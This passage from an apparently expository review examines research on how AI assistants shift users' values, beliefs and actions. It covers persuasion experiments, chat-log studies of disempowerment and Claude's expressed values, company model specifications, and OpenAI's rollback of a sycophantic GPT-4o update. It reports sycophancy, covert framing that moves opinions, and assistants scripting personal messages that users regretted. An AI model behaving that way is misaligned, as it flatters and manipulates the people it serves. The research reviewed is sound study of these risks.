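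The changes seem to have lasted, but the design makes this hard to establish. A person whose usual rating is 6 might answer 8 one day and 5 another. If researchers select the people who answered 8 and ask them again, the new ratings will tend to be lower even if nothing has happened in between. This effect, called regression to the mean, lowers high ratings and raises low ones, which is also what the chatbot was meant to do.

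Teng and colleagues checked whether ratings would have changed without discussion by looking separately at the high-rated and low-rated acts that participants had not discussed. Those ratings did not change during the session, which is good evidence that the chatbot had an immediate effect, although participants may have remembered the ratings they gave five minutes earlier. Two weeks later, ratings of the high-rated undiscussed acts had fallen significantly, so part of the lasting move towards leniency would probably have happened without the chatbot. The paper tests for persistence by comparing the second rating with the third. To show how much of the two-week change came from the chatbot, it would need to compare the change from the first rating to the third for discussed and undiscussed acts that started equally high.

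The chatbot also argued towards the middle of the scale, unless the person's first rating was exactly 5, in which case it picked a direction at random. Five minutes of thinking about an act might moderate an extreme judgment without any persuasion, and people who chatted about cats did not do that thinking. Researchers could separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of thinking by choosing the chatbot's direction at random for every act.

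An assistant can also change people's opinions without being told to take a side. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied 616 people in Britain. Participants either talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, or recorded their own views as a control group. On an 11-point scale, the version of GPT-4o with no assigned position moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough", relative to the control group. Versions told to hold a position moved people 0.96 points towards "not far enough" or 0.38 points towards "too far". Participants found the versions about equally persuasive, although their effects differed. When the model flattered people or avoided challenging them, they felt that it shared their views, but their opinions moved no further.

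### Rival explanations

Rahman's thinking partner may have changed which values came to mind without changing the values themselves. Psychologists call this priming, in which a recent experience briefly makes some ideas come to mind more easily. Someone who has just spent ten minutes discussing salaries and scholarships may find "it is important to her to be successful" a better description of herself than she would have beforehand. The change faded quickly, which fits this explanation well. Rahman and colleagues favour a similar one, in which the conversation temporarily makes some values more active without altering a person's lasting priorities.

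If they are right, the man with the job offer has no new values an hour later, but he may already have accepted the job. The standard would have moved only while he was deciding, and a follow-up survey would miss the change. The study cannot show how long such a shift lasts, because participants moved straight on to another dilemma. The shift may have faded with time, or the new dilemma may have replaced it. Researchers could test these explanations by giving some participants the last questionnaire after a break, with no third dilemma.

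Asking people about their values can itself change their answers. All four groups filled in the same questionnaires, so this alone cannot explain the gap between them. But the first questionnaire may have made participants alert to their values, which might have affected what they discussed with the assistant. If so, people who had not seen the questionnaire might not have shifted. Researchers could test this by letting a random half of participants skip the first questionnaire. They could still compare group averages, but could not tell which of the people who skipped it had shifted.

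The participants were also advising strangers. Advice tends to focus on what would be ideal, and someone who tells an 18-year-old to defy his stepfather doesn't have to live with the consequences. The values that rose were mainly achievement and power, whereas independence belongs to openness, so participants do not seem to have simply come to favour independence. People deciding for themselves might shift less, because they have thought about the matter for months and know what they stand to lose, or more, because they would talk for longer and the assistant could flatter them. Rahman and colleagues did not vary how much participants had at stake, so their study is weak evidence in either direction.

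The choice of control group affects what each study can show.

| Study | The assistant's task | What the control group did | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Help the user think | Read a fixed AI text | New considerations, time spent |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Suggest sentences for one side | Wrote without help | Exposure to any suggestions |
| Teng and colleagues | Change a moral rating | Chatted about something else | Thinking about the act |
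| Frantzi and colleagues, no position | Discuss feminism | Recorded their own views | Time spent, new arguments |

Rahman's fixed text only restated what was already in the dilemma, whereas a live model could add something new. The chat groups also took about 3.7 minutes longer, so their shift could have come from new content, the extra time or the exchange itself.

There is some evidence that interacting with an assistant adds to its influence. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people, following up the work of Jakesch and colleagues. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Rahman and colleagues note that the assistant shifted attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as fixed text, and that warnings about the bias did not help. However, the assistant in these experiments favoured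 one side.

A better control for a thinking partner would be reading another participant's conversation about the same dilemma. Readers would see the same kind of content for about as long, but would not take part. Another group could think about the dilemma alone for ten minutes, which would show how much people change their minds without any AI.

### Learning or interference

Suppose the conversation really did change what the man with the job offer values. He may have realised that he had been using his relationship as an excuse to avoid a risk, which looks like learning. Or the assistant may have kept bringing up the salary until little else seemed important, which looks like interference. His score would change in the same way in either case.

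How long a change in a user's values lasts does not show whether it came from insight or from a chatbot with a hidden aim. An insight can fade by the next task, and the chatbot's effect can last for weeks.

A more promising test is whether the change depends on new information. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 336 Americans whether defence spending should rise or fall, before and after they talked to one of three chatbots. The researchers designed the chatbots to give the same facts, but one framed them to favour cuts, one to favour increases, and one neutrally. People's answers moved with the framing. If the chatbots did give the same facts, new information cannot explain this effect.

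Some people moved the other way. About a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and over half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases. These figures are uncertain, partly because the researchers left out 178 of the 514 people recruited, including those who ended the conversation early. If people who disliked their chatbot's framing were more likely to leave, the results would overstate how easily people are persuaded.

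Framing does not always interfere with people's values. For example, a reminder that the money could pay for schools might help someone apply a value she already holds. But an assistant can mislead people with true information by choosing only the facts that favour one side.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging an AI's influence against deliberative polling, a process that many people already consider fair. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions competing experts and discusses an issue in small groups, and researchers measure their opinions before and after. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models. Most participants discussed policy proposals from four such polls, while a control group discussed travel. On average, opinions in the policy group tended to move in the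 same direction as in the polls, but the control group showed no such pattern. Participants liked some models much less than others, but the models hardly differed in how they moved opinions.

That is mildly reassuring, but the match was only partial. The polls had brought Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer together on a scale from 0 to 10, whereas the AI conversations left the gap about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which the study did not test. They also acknowledge that a similar change in opinion can come from a different process, and that an AI could move people in another direction by informing them better than a poll does.

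The method would be harder to apply to personal values, because a citizens' assembly can deliberate about a carbon target but can't establish how much the man should care about his career. Matching averages could also hide opposite effects on different people.

An experiment could test for learning without deciding in advance what people ought to value. Researchers would randomly assign participants to one of two accurate assistants that emphasise different sides of a real decision. Two weeks later, all participants would see the considerations raised by both assistants and answer the values questionnaire again. If each group had learned something the other had missed, the groups' average values should converge after both had seen all the considerations. A remaining gap would mean that people's values still depended on which assistant they had used.

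The researchers could then show each participant her own conversation, tell her how her group had shifted, and ask whether she stood by the change. Rahman and colleagues told participants afterwards that the study had been about shifts in their values, but did not measure those values again. Participants' answers would need careful interpretation, because some people would reject a good insight on learning that a machine had prompted it. A comparison group could read a balanced text by a human author and then get the same kind of feedback, to show how much people back away from any influence that researchers point out.

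Until such experiments exist, a trial can at least score an assistant against three sets of values: those each participant stated before using it, those they stated afterwards, and the average values of a control group measured at that later point. If the assistant scores well against all three, it matters little whether participants' values changed. If it scores well only against the values stated afterwards, researchers should not count that as success until they know why those values changed.

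## Records of real conversations

Participants in experiments usually advise strangers or discuss a subject that a researcher picked. Records of ordinary use contain the quarrels, job offers and apologies that people choose to bring to an assistant, and the companies that run assistants hold many millions of these records. The records are very private, so researchers have looked for ways to study them without reading them.

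### Studying chats without reading them

Removing names does not make a chat history anonymous. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. They then deleted the messages in which people explicitly stated their age, gender or similar details, and used a language model to infer each person's age bracket, gender and country from the rest. The model's inferences were accurate only for people who matched its default assumptions.

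The alternative is to have a model process the conversations and to show people only grouped results. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built for this and has since renamed Anthropic Insights. If the woman who quarrelled with her friend had used Claude, the tool would have handled her conversation as follows:

- A model answers a question about the conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. The answer might be "write an apology to a friend".
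- Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar lists, and groups the ones that are close together.
- The tool discards any group that comes from too few conversations or too few accounts.
- A model gives each remaining group a title and a summary, and a final check removes groups that still reveal something private.

An analyst would see only a title such as "help with messages to friends" and its share of all conversations. To test the tool, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. The tool put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. An audit of its results for 5,000 real conversations found no groups containing private information.

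But recognising that a conversation is about an apology is much easier than judging whether it led someone to act against her values. The results also depend on how a researcher words the question. Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups use the tool. The groups first tried their questions on a public dataset, where they could check the answers against the conversations. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude users' conversations. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

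Even a perfect classifier could only work with what people typed. The record of the woman's conversation would show that she asked for honesty and got two drafts. It would not show which draft she sent, how her friend replied or what she thought a week later, unless she came back and reported it. One of the outside groups, at Stanford, found that people usually adapted Claude's output, but the records can't show what they changed after leaving the chat.

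### Beliefs, value judgments and actions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used the tool to look for conversations that could lead people away from their own values. They consider people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not true to their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. Like Schwartz, they define values as lasting principles, and they hold that people have to discover these for themselves.

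They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince him that the forest is degraded scrubland, which would distort his beliefs. It might pressure him into ranking economic needs above nature when he otherwise wouldn't, which would distort his value judgment. Or he might know the facts, want to protect the forest, and ask the assistant for a public comment, but get one that does not express his position, which would distort his action.

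Because transcripts rarely show what a person values, the team rated each conversation's potential for these harms as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, mild meant that the assistant failed to correct a small error, and severe meant that it confirmed a delusion or made up information. For value judgments, the scale ran from users occasionally asking for the assistant's opinion to systematically relying on it to judge right and wrong. For actions, it ran from asking whether to send an email now or tomorrow to handing over decisions in many areas of life.

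The last two scales measure how much a user delegates, not whether the result fits her values. Under the coding rules, an assistant that writes a significant personal message with little input from the user has moderate potential to distort her actions. The woman's request could therefore have received the same rating whether she sent the flattering draft or the frank one.

### How often it happens

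The sample was 1,499,397 conversations on Claude's consumer service in one week of December 2025. A small model screened out those of little relevance, such as purely technical requests, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 110,233. The table combines figures from the paper and Anthropic's summary of it. The last column covers conversations in which the user's words suggested the harm had occurred.

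| Potential harm | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Inauthentic value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions at odds with values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The risk was highest in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the harms (closer to 9.5% in a chart in Anthropic's summary). The figure was about 5% for healthcare and for society and culture, and under 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. The average over all conversations is therefore a poor estimate of the risk for someone who mainly uses an assistant to discuss her marriage.

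Where beliefs were at risk, the assistant most often agreed with what the user already thought, typically about another person's thoughts or feelings. It rarely made things up outright. Where value judgments were at risk, it most often passed a verdict on someone's character, such as calling a partner "toxic". In nearly all the conversations that put value judgments at risk, users had asked for the verdict. Where actions were at risk, the assistant most often wrote a complete script, usually for a personal relationship. Some users asked for every message to a romantic interest, and the assistant gave them the wording, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before sending it.

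Rates per conversation do not show how many people are affected. Moderate or severe potential to distort actions appeared in 0.88% of conversations. If everyone faced the same risk, about 16% of people would encounter it at least once in 20 conversations. If the same few people encountered it in every conversation, the figure would be 0.88%. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow a person from one to the next. The choice of unit can make a large difference. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of weekly users but only 0.03% of messages.

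### How far to trust the ratings

To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, covering the three harms and the user's vulnerability, attachment to the assistant, dependence on it and tendency to treat it as an authority. Claude Opus 4.5's ratings matched theirs exactly in 74.3% of cases and were within one level in 96.3%. On a four-level scale, though, a classifier that always answered "mild" would also be within one level unless the right answer was "severe".

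For rare events, the classifier's false alarm rate matters more. The classifier rated about 1,140 conversations as severe for distorted beliefs. If it had wrongly given that rating to just 1% of the 110,233 conversations it examined, the resulting 1,100 or so false alarms would account for nearly all of the severe ratings. A check of 50 conversations, which deliberately included many that looked severe, is far too small to rule this out. In a separate test, the screening model made the opposite error, discarding 11.7% of the conversations that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe for one of the harms. Sharma and colleagues say that the method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

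They also found that the harms were more likely when users were vulnerable, attached, dependent or deferential. Overlapping definitions probably explain part of the link with deference. If a user tells the assistant that she trusts its judgment above her own, her statement counts both as deference and towards a severe rating for value judgments. The link with vulnerability is more informative, because none of the three harms is defined by a bereavement or a lost job.

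### Messages that people regretted

About 270 conversations contained signs that someone had acted against their values. The clearest evidence comes from about 50 of these, in which people had sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many said they immediately regretted it. The messages had often led to rejection, blocking or a worse quarrel.

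As with the woman's flattering draft, some of this regret may concern only the outcome. The group's summary includes phrases such as "you made me do stupid things", which could mean just that the message went down badly. But it also includes "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", which are complaints about the message itself. (A model wrote the summary, and its phrases illustrate what people said without quoting them exactly.)

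The woman would probably not have been counted, because her regret came a week later and few people return to an old chat to say they have changed their minds. Sharma and colleagues therefore think the true rate is probably higher. That seems likely for regret, though they had only a handful of confirmed examples to check this classifier against.

The team found no confirmed cases of inauthentic value judgments, which is weak evidence that there were none. A user knows when she has sent a message, but she may not notice that she has adopted an assistant's view of her marriage, because she may think she now sees the marriage clearly. To detect the change, researchers need to know what she valued beforehand. Experiments can measure this, but a transcript usually doesn't show it. The team also had no real example of an inauthentic value judgment on which to test whether the classifier would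 recognise one.

People who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them. Some thanked Claude for opening their eyes and then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages.

### Thumbs up

Claude's users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which also shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. For each of the three harms, conversations with moderate or severe potential for that harm had a higher share of positive ratings.

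The pattern partly reversed when people seemed to have acted. Approval was below average if there were signs that a user's actions or value judgments had gone against their values, but above average if the user had adopted a false belief. It is tempting to conclude that people change their minds once they face the consequences, as the buyers did when they rated shopping advice a second time. But the classifier looked for expressions of regret to identify distorted actions, and for remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" to identify adopted beliefs. Someone who has just written that the assistant made her do something stupid is unlikely to click thumbs up. The low ratings therefore largely repeat what the classifier had already picked out. (It is also unclear what the rating for value judgments refers to, since the team reports being unable to find any confirmed examples.)

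The higher approval for potentially harmful conversations is also hard to interpret. People choose whether to rate, and they may do so mainly when an answer is unusually good or bad. Someone whose code fails can click thumbs down right away, but someone who gets bad advice about her marriage may not find out for months. However, Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so the difference between coding and personal advice can't fully explain it.

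Timing may also contribute. Positive ratings rose from about 77% in the first six months to about 83% in the summer and autumn of 2025, and flagged conversations became more common over the same period. Suppose that there were two equally large batches of ratings, and that flagged conversations made up 2% of the first and 6% of the second. If users rated them exactly like all the others, 77% positive and then 83%, the overall approval rate would be 80%. The rate for flagged conversations would be

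(2 × 77% + 6 × 83%) / 8 = 81.5%,

because more of them came from the later batch. Users would seem to prefer them by 1.5 points without preferring them at all. The team could check this by comparing flagged and unflagged conversations within each month, but the paper describes no such comparison.

The rise in flagged conversations is hard to interpret. It was steepest from about June 2025, soon after Anthropic released new models, but it continued for months, which a single release would not explain. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Or, as the models made fewer basic mistakes, users may have sent less feedback about those, so personal conversations made up a larger share of the feedback.

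### What a preference model rewards

A preference model trained on ratings like these might teach an assistant to take over people's decisions. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 3,600 artificial conversations, kept the 360 most likely to provoke a disempowering reply, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They then picked the reply that the preference model scored highest from increasingly large sets of candidates. The share of disempowering replies neither rose nor fell much as the sets grew, whereas it should have risen if the preference model favoured such replies in general.

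So the preference model neither encouraged nor discouraged such replies overall, although it scored them higher in some cases. In one example, a user has a report due at five, has not eaten by early afternoon, and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". Both replies tell the user to eat first and then go back to the report. One gives orders as specific as setting a 45-minute timer. The other also says that the user knows the situation best and asks what seems doable. The commanding reply scored 0.838 and the other −0.139. If these scores work as in the Bradley-Terry model, the preference model predicts that people would choose the commanding reply about 73% of the time.

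The user asked for a decision about lunch and got one, so it is hard to see what they lost. In another example, a divorcing father whose daughter is crying in her room wants to know what to do that night. In the lower-scoring reply, the assistant asks him what he would have needed at the age of eight. Many people would prefer the direct answer and still be glad of it a week later. The team selected these examples because the preference model had scored the disempowering reply higher, and they acknowledge that the model that sorted the replies sometimes treated near-identical ones differently.

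### Do users prefer what harms them?

In randomised trials, people have preferred a chatbot that endorsed their side of a quarrel, even though it made them less willing to apologise. It is therefore plausible that users sometimes like conversations that harm them. The conversation records show that people also seek such help in real life, about their own partners and relatives, and that some of them regret it. The records do not show that users like the harm itself, or even that most of the flagged conversations did any harm.

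Some people also want to defer, and may have good reasons. Patients follow doctors' advice, and exhausted parents ask friends to make decisions for them. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is not harmful in itself, and mention a lasting desire to defer as one possible explanation for the ratings. A person who agonises over every message might decide, after careful thought, to let an assistant write for her. Her conversations could receive a severe rating even though she was acting on a reflective value.

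Researchers could separate these cases by contacting a random sample of consenting users a week after they asked for help with a personal decision. They would ask whether users had followed the advice, still approved of it, and would want the assistant to decide again. If users in flagged conversations gave more thumbs up at the time than other users but approved less of the advice a week later, that would be good evidence that they had preferred something they did not endorse. The current ratings support only the narrower conclusion that users rarely rate an assistant poorly at the moment it takes over a decision.

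### The values Claude expresses

An assistant can also influence people through the considerations it brings up. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, used the same tool to find out which values Claude expresses. From 700,000 conversations in a week of February 2025, when most people were using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they kept the 308,210 in which the reply depended more on judgment than on fact. A model then listed the values in Claude's replies, in one to four words each, including both those Claude stated and those its choices implied. For example, if a user complained about his job and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the model might record "personal agency".

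Huang and colleagues counted any consideration that seemed to guide a reply as a value, which produced 3,307 different labels. Practical values such as efficiency made up 31.4% of all mentions, and values to do with knowledge, such as accuracy, made up 22.2%. The rest were social (21.4%), protective (13.9%) and personal (11.1%). The two most common labels were helpfulness, in 23.4% of conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%. Many of the labels are not values in Schwartz's sense, because the study counted "clarity" in a product description the same way as "honesty" in a marriage.

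To protect users' privacy, the model recorded only the values they had stated outright. It found none in 54.9% of the conversations. When a differently worded question also included values that users had strongly implied, the figure fell to 35.7%. Six reviewers checked the results for 80 conversations and accepted the list of Claude's values in 98.8% of cases. They judged whether a finished list was reasonable, which is easier than producing the same list independently. The team did not test whether the reviewers agreed with each other.

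Claude's values varied with the task. To measure this, the team compared how often a value and a task occurred together with how often they would if they were unrelated. If O is the observed number and E the expected number, the score is

(O − E) / √(E(1 − p)(1 − q)),

where p is the value's share of all mentions and q is the task's share. Suppose that "healthy boundaries" makes up 1% of 100,000 mentions and relationship advice 2%. We would expect 20 mentions of healthy boundaries in relationship advice. If there were 80, the score would be about 13.6, well above the 4.33 that the team required. (The score grows with the amount of data, so a high one shows that a link is real, not that it is strong.) Healthy boundaries did stand out in relationship advice, as did historical accuracy in discussions of controversial events and human agency in discussions of technology ethics.

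This variation is hard to judge from labels alone. A user who wants to save a friendship may benefit from hearing about boundaries, or may come to care more about protecting herself.

### Is mirroring alignment?

Huang and colleagues also classified how Claude responded to users' values and measured how often it "mirrored" them, meaning that the same label appeared for both the user and Claude. The mirroring rates come from a second, larger sample.

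| Claude's response | Share of conversations where users expressed or implied values | Mirroring rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 44% | 20.1% |
| Mild support | 23% | 20.1% |
| Neutral acknowledgment | 15% | 0.0% |
| Reframing | 10% | 15.3% |
| Mild resistance | 4% | 9.2% |
| Strong resistance | 5% | 1.2% |

Claude supported users' values in two thirds of these conversations. Reframing, in which it acknowledged a concern but suggested another way of looking at it, was most typical of conversations about mental health and relationships. Strong resistance mostly occurred when users seemed to want harmful or explicit content. These figures describe models that Anthropic has since replaced. The older Claude 3 Opus showed both strong support and strong resistance more often than they did.

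Huang and colleagues leave open whether mirroring is appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy. Some of the mirroring they measured follows from their method, because they instructed the model that identified Claude's values to look for places where Claude endorsed the user's. Some matches also occur by chance. Claude expressed professionalism in 69.1% of conversations where the user did, but also in 22.9% of all conversations. Since chance matches should also appear in neutral responses, the reported rate of exactly zero mirroring there is suspicious and may come from how the team processed that group.

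A shared label can also hide a difference in meaning. Users expressed "authenticity" more often than any other value, but it came up most often in writing marketing content, and writing an advertisement that sounds authentic does not make its author more authentic. If the woman had said that honesty mattered most to her, and the assistant had praised honesty and then written the misleading draft, the values recorded for each of them could still have matched.

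The labels don't record who raised a value first, either. If Claude mentioned healthy boundaries in its first reply and the user then took up the phrase, this would count as Claude mirroring the user. In experiments, short conversations have changed which values people rate as important, so some of the matches may result from Claude's influence on the user.

The two studies also treat agreement differently. Sharma and colleagues' rules for value judgments exclude conversations in which the assistant mainly validates judgments the user has already made, because the user is expressing her own values. This prevents a classifier from labelling people's own convictions as distortions. But a person may not hold a judgment made in anger for long. If the woman had written that her friend deserved to be dropped, and the assistant had warmly agreed, this would probably not have counted as a distortion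 of her values under the rules. Asking whether she would still think so next week would have mirrored her less and might have served her better. Reframing carries the opposite risk, because the assistant may replace a value that the user does hold with one that its developers prefer.

An experiment could distinguish responsiveness from sycophancy better than counting labels can. Researchers could send an assistant the same account of the cancelled trip twice, once with honesty as the woman's stated priority and once with sparing her friend's feelings. A responsive assistant should change how much the message reveals and how gently. It should give the same answer both times to whether the woman had treated her friend badly, because the facts are the same. If that answer also shifted towards what she seemed to want, the assistant would be flattering her, even if it repeated her values word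 for word.

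## What designers intend and what users experience

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written that their assistants should not flatter people. But in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT's main model because it flattered people too much. An assistant's behaviour can diverge from its developer's intentions at several stages between the developer writing them down and a user reading a reply.

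### Where an intention gets lost

In 1986 the cognitive scientist Donald Norman described two difficulties people have with machines. The "gulf of execution" is the distance between what a person wants and the actions the machine accepts. The "gulf of evaluation" is the effort it takes to work out what the machine has done and whether it was the right thing. Someone who wants a warm room and finds only a dial numbered 1 to 5 faces the first gulf. If she turns the dial and can't tell whether the heating is on, she faces the second.

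Chatbots seem to remove the gulf of execution, because people can ask for things in their own words. The woman who quarrelled with her friend could ask for honesty in one sentence. But the gulf of evaluation remains wide, because a fluent draft looks finished even if it doesn't do what she asked.

Developers training a model face the same gulfs that Norman described for users. A developer who wants an assistant to be candid cannot set its candour directly. She has to turn her aim into something that a training algorithm can use, such as written rules or raters' votes, and the raters may reward answers that merely sound candid. Training on those signals may also teach the model some other way to earn the same scores, such as starting replies with "to be honest". Even if the assistant does become candid, a user may read its candour as coldness.

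*Designing Social Actors* (Alberts, 2024) is mostly concerned with how users experience the way a system treats them. The thesis opens with a fictional smartphone user, Sam, whose apps greet, coax and reproach her from the moment she wakes up. Her therapy chatbot asks whether she is mad at it, and she wonders how she has managed to disappoint all her wellbeing apps. The people who designed these messages presumably meant them kindly, but Alberts argues that good intentions do not determine how users experience them. Too much flattery can seem manipulative, and too much help patronising.

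### What the companies want for users

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to behave. Anthropic uses the text in training and wrote it primarily for Claude to read. It wants Claude to consider what users are asking for, the goal behind the request, the standards they would take for granted, their right to make decisions about their own lives, and their long-term wellbeing. Several of these resemble items on Gabriel's list of things an AI system might follow. Gabriel presented the items as alternatives, whereas Claude is supposed to balance all five considerations.

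Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to be sycophantic or to encourage people to rely on it when that isn't in their interest. They accept the kinds of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can write it for her unless she has said she wants to improve her own skills. Claude can also give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to. They want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. We go back to such a friend because they add something to our lives, not because we feel compelled to.

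This makes reflective endorsement an official aim of a major product. However, Claude can't wait a week and ask the woman what she thinks of her message, so it has to guess what she would endorse. Infante and colleagues' doubts about "true" preferences apply most strongly to such guesses. Anthropic also wants people to leave conversations "feeling better off", by which it clearly means a more lasting benefit than a good mood. But the woman felt better off on the evening she sent the flattering draft, so a developer who measured only that feeling would reward the wrong draft.

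OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) puts more emphasis on freedom. The October 2025 version describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers", and the company aims to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that some rules are fixed, while others are defaults that users or developers can change. Avoiding sycophancy and being truthful are both defaults, but only an explicit instruction can override truthfulness, so that the assistant does not change its account of the facts to suit the user's mood.

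OpenAI also states that it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". To do that, it has to know which time benefits users, and Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows that it can't learn this from usage data alone.

The companies disagree about how much an assistant should use its own judgment. OpenAI does not want its models to pursue the good of humanity as a goal of their own, because the company would then be deciding moral questions for everyone. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules. They worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. A rule that seems caring would then have caused a failure between training and behaviour.

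If the woman had asked outright for a flattering message, both companies' assistants would probably have written one. Claude would have had somewhat more reason to voice a doubt first, because its instructions include paying attention to her long-term wellbeing.

Many people also use these models through another company's product. Askell and colleagues allow such a company to tell Claude not to discuss emotionally difficult subjects, and the user may never see the instruction. If she finds the assistant cold, she can't tell whether Anthropic, the other company or a flaw in training is responsible. OpenAI notes that the Model Spec covers only the model, while memory, monitoring and other features also affect what users experience.

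### How closely models follow the documents

Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as intended. OpenAI gives four reasons. Training may lag behind changes to the Model Spec, it may accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then fail in unfamiliar situations.

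Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave. They used 596 short conversations that test 225 parts of the document. GPT-5 Thinking scored each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a reply passed if its median score was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

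The model that did the grading also received the highest score. The researchers checked the scoring guidelines against human judgments of sample replies, which reduces but does not remove the risk that the grader favoured its own style. Guo and Wolfe point out that some of the improvement since GPT-4o comes from measuring an older model against newer rules. With 596 tests, the two-point gap between the top models could easily be due to chance.

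The tests average fewer than three conversations for each part of the Model Spec and concentrate on simple, everyday requests. They would probably miss an assistant that becomes more flattering over months as it learns what a user likes to hear. More fundamentally, a reply passes if it follows OpenAI's rules, and no users judge whether the reply was good for them.

### What the public asks for

The people who write rules for AI assistants may want different things from the people who use them. In 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, Maurice Jakesch and others published a survey of a representative sample of 743 Americans, 755 online crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners. The practitioners considered "responsible AI" values less important than the public did, and emphasised different ones. The survey shows that a development team can't simply rely on its own priorities. It doesn't show that the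 public was right, because practitioners may have been more aware of the trade-offs each value involves.

In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of an exercise it calls "collective alignment". More than 1,000 people from various countries ranked possible answers to contentious requests, and OpenAI compared their rankings with what its Model Spec implied. The rankings mostly agreed with the Spec. Where they did not, OpenAI drafted possible changes to it, then adopted some and declined or postponed others.

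So the public had some influence on the rules, but the participants were judging answers at first sight and had no say over whether OpenAI accepted their objections. Their lack of say matters because few Americans trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. In a survey of 51,993 Americans by Anthropic (2026), only 15% did, compared with 20% who trusted the federal government and 43% who trusted independent experts.

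The same survey suggests that the public shares Anthropic's caution about reliance. When people picked their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, therapy and reducing loneliness came last, though someone could want both and still prefer three other options. 56% were worried about cognitive dependency, meaning that people become unable to think for themselves.

Only about a fifth of Americans who worried about dependency on AI would feel significant disruption if it became unavailable the next day, compared with about a third of those who did not worry. These rounded figures imply that about 11% of Americans were worried and would feel disrupted, while about 15% would feel disrupted but were not worried. A company that protected people from dependence in response to public worry would therefore often be protecting people who did not share that worry.

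### The update that flattered users

OpenAI's Model Spec already had a section against sycophancy when the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's accounts, published on 29 April and 2 May, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

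Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the old signal gives a frank answer 6 points and a flattering one 4, while users' clicks give them 3 and 6. If the clicks have a weight of w and the old signal a weight of 1 − w, the frank answer scores

6(1 − w) + 3w = 6 − 3w,

and the flattering one scores

4(1 − w) + 6w = 4 + 2w.

The flattering answer scores higher once w is above 0.4, so clicks can change which answer training favours even when they count for less than half of the score.

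OpenAI's automated tests before the release looked good, and the small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because, like the new training signal, it largely measured whether people liked what they got. Customers' first ratings in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues failed to reveal a bad assistant for the same reason. The expert testers' unease was better evidence, although it was not quantified.

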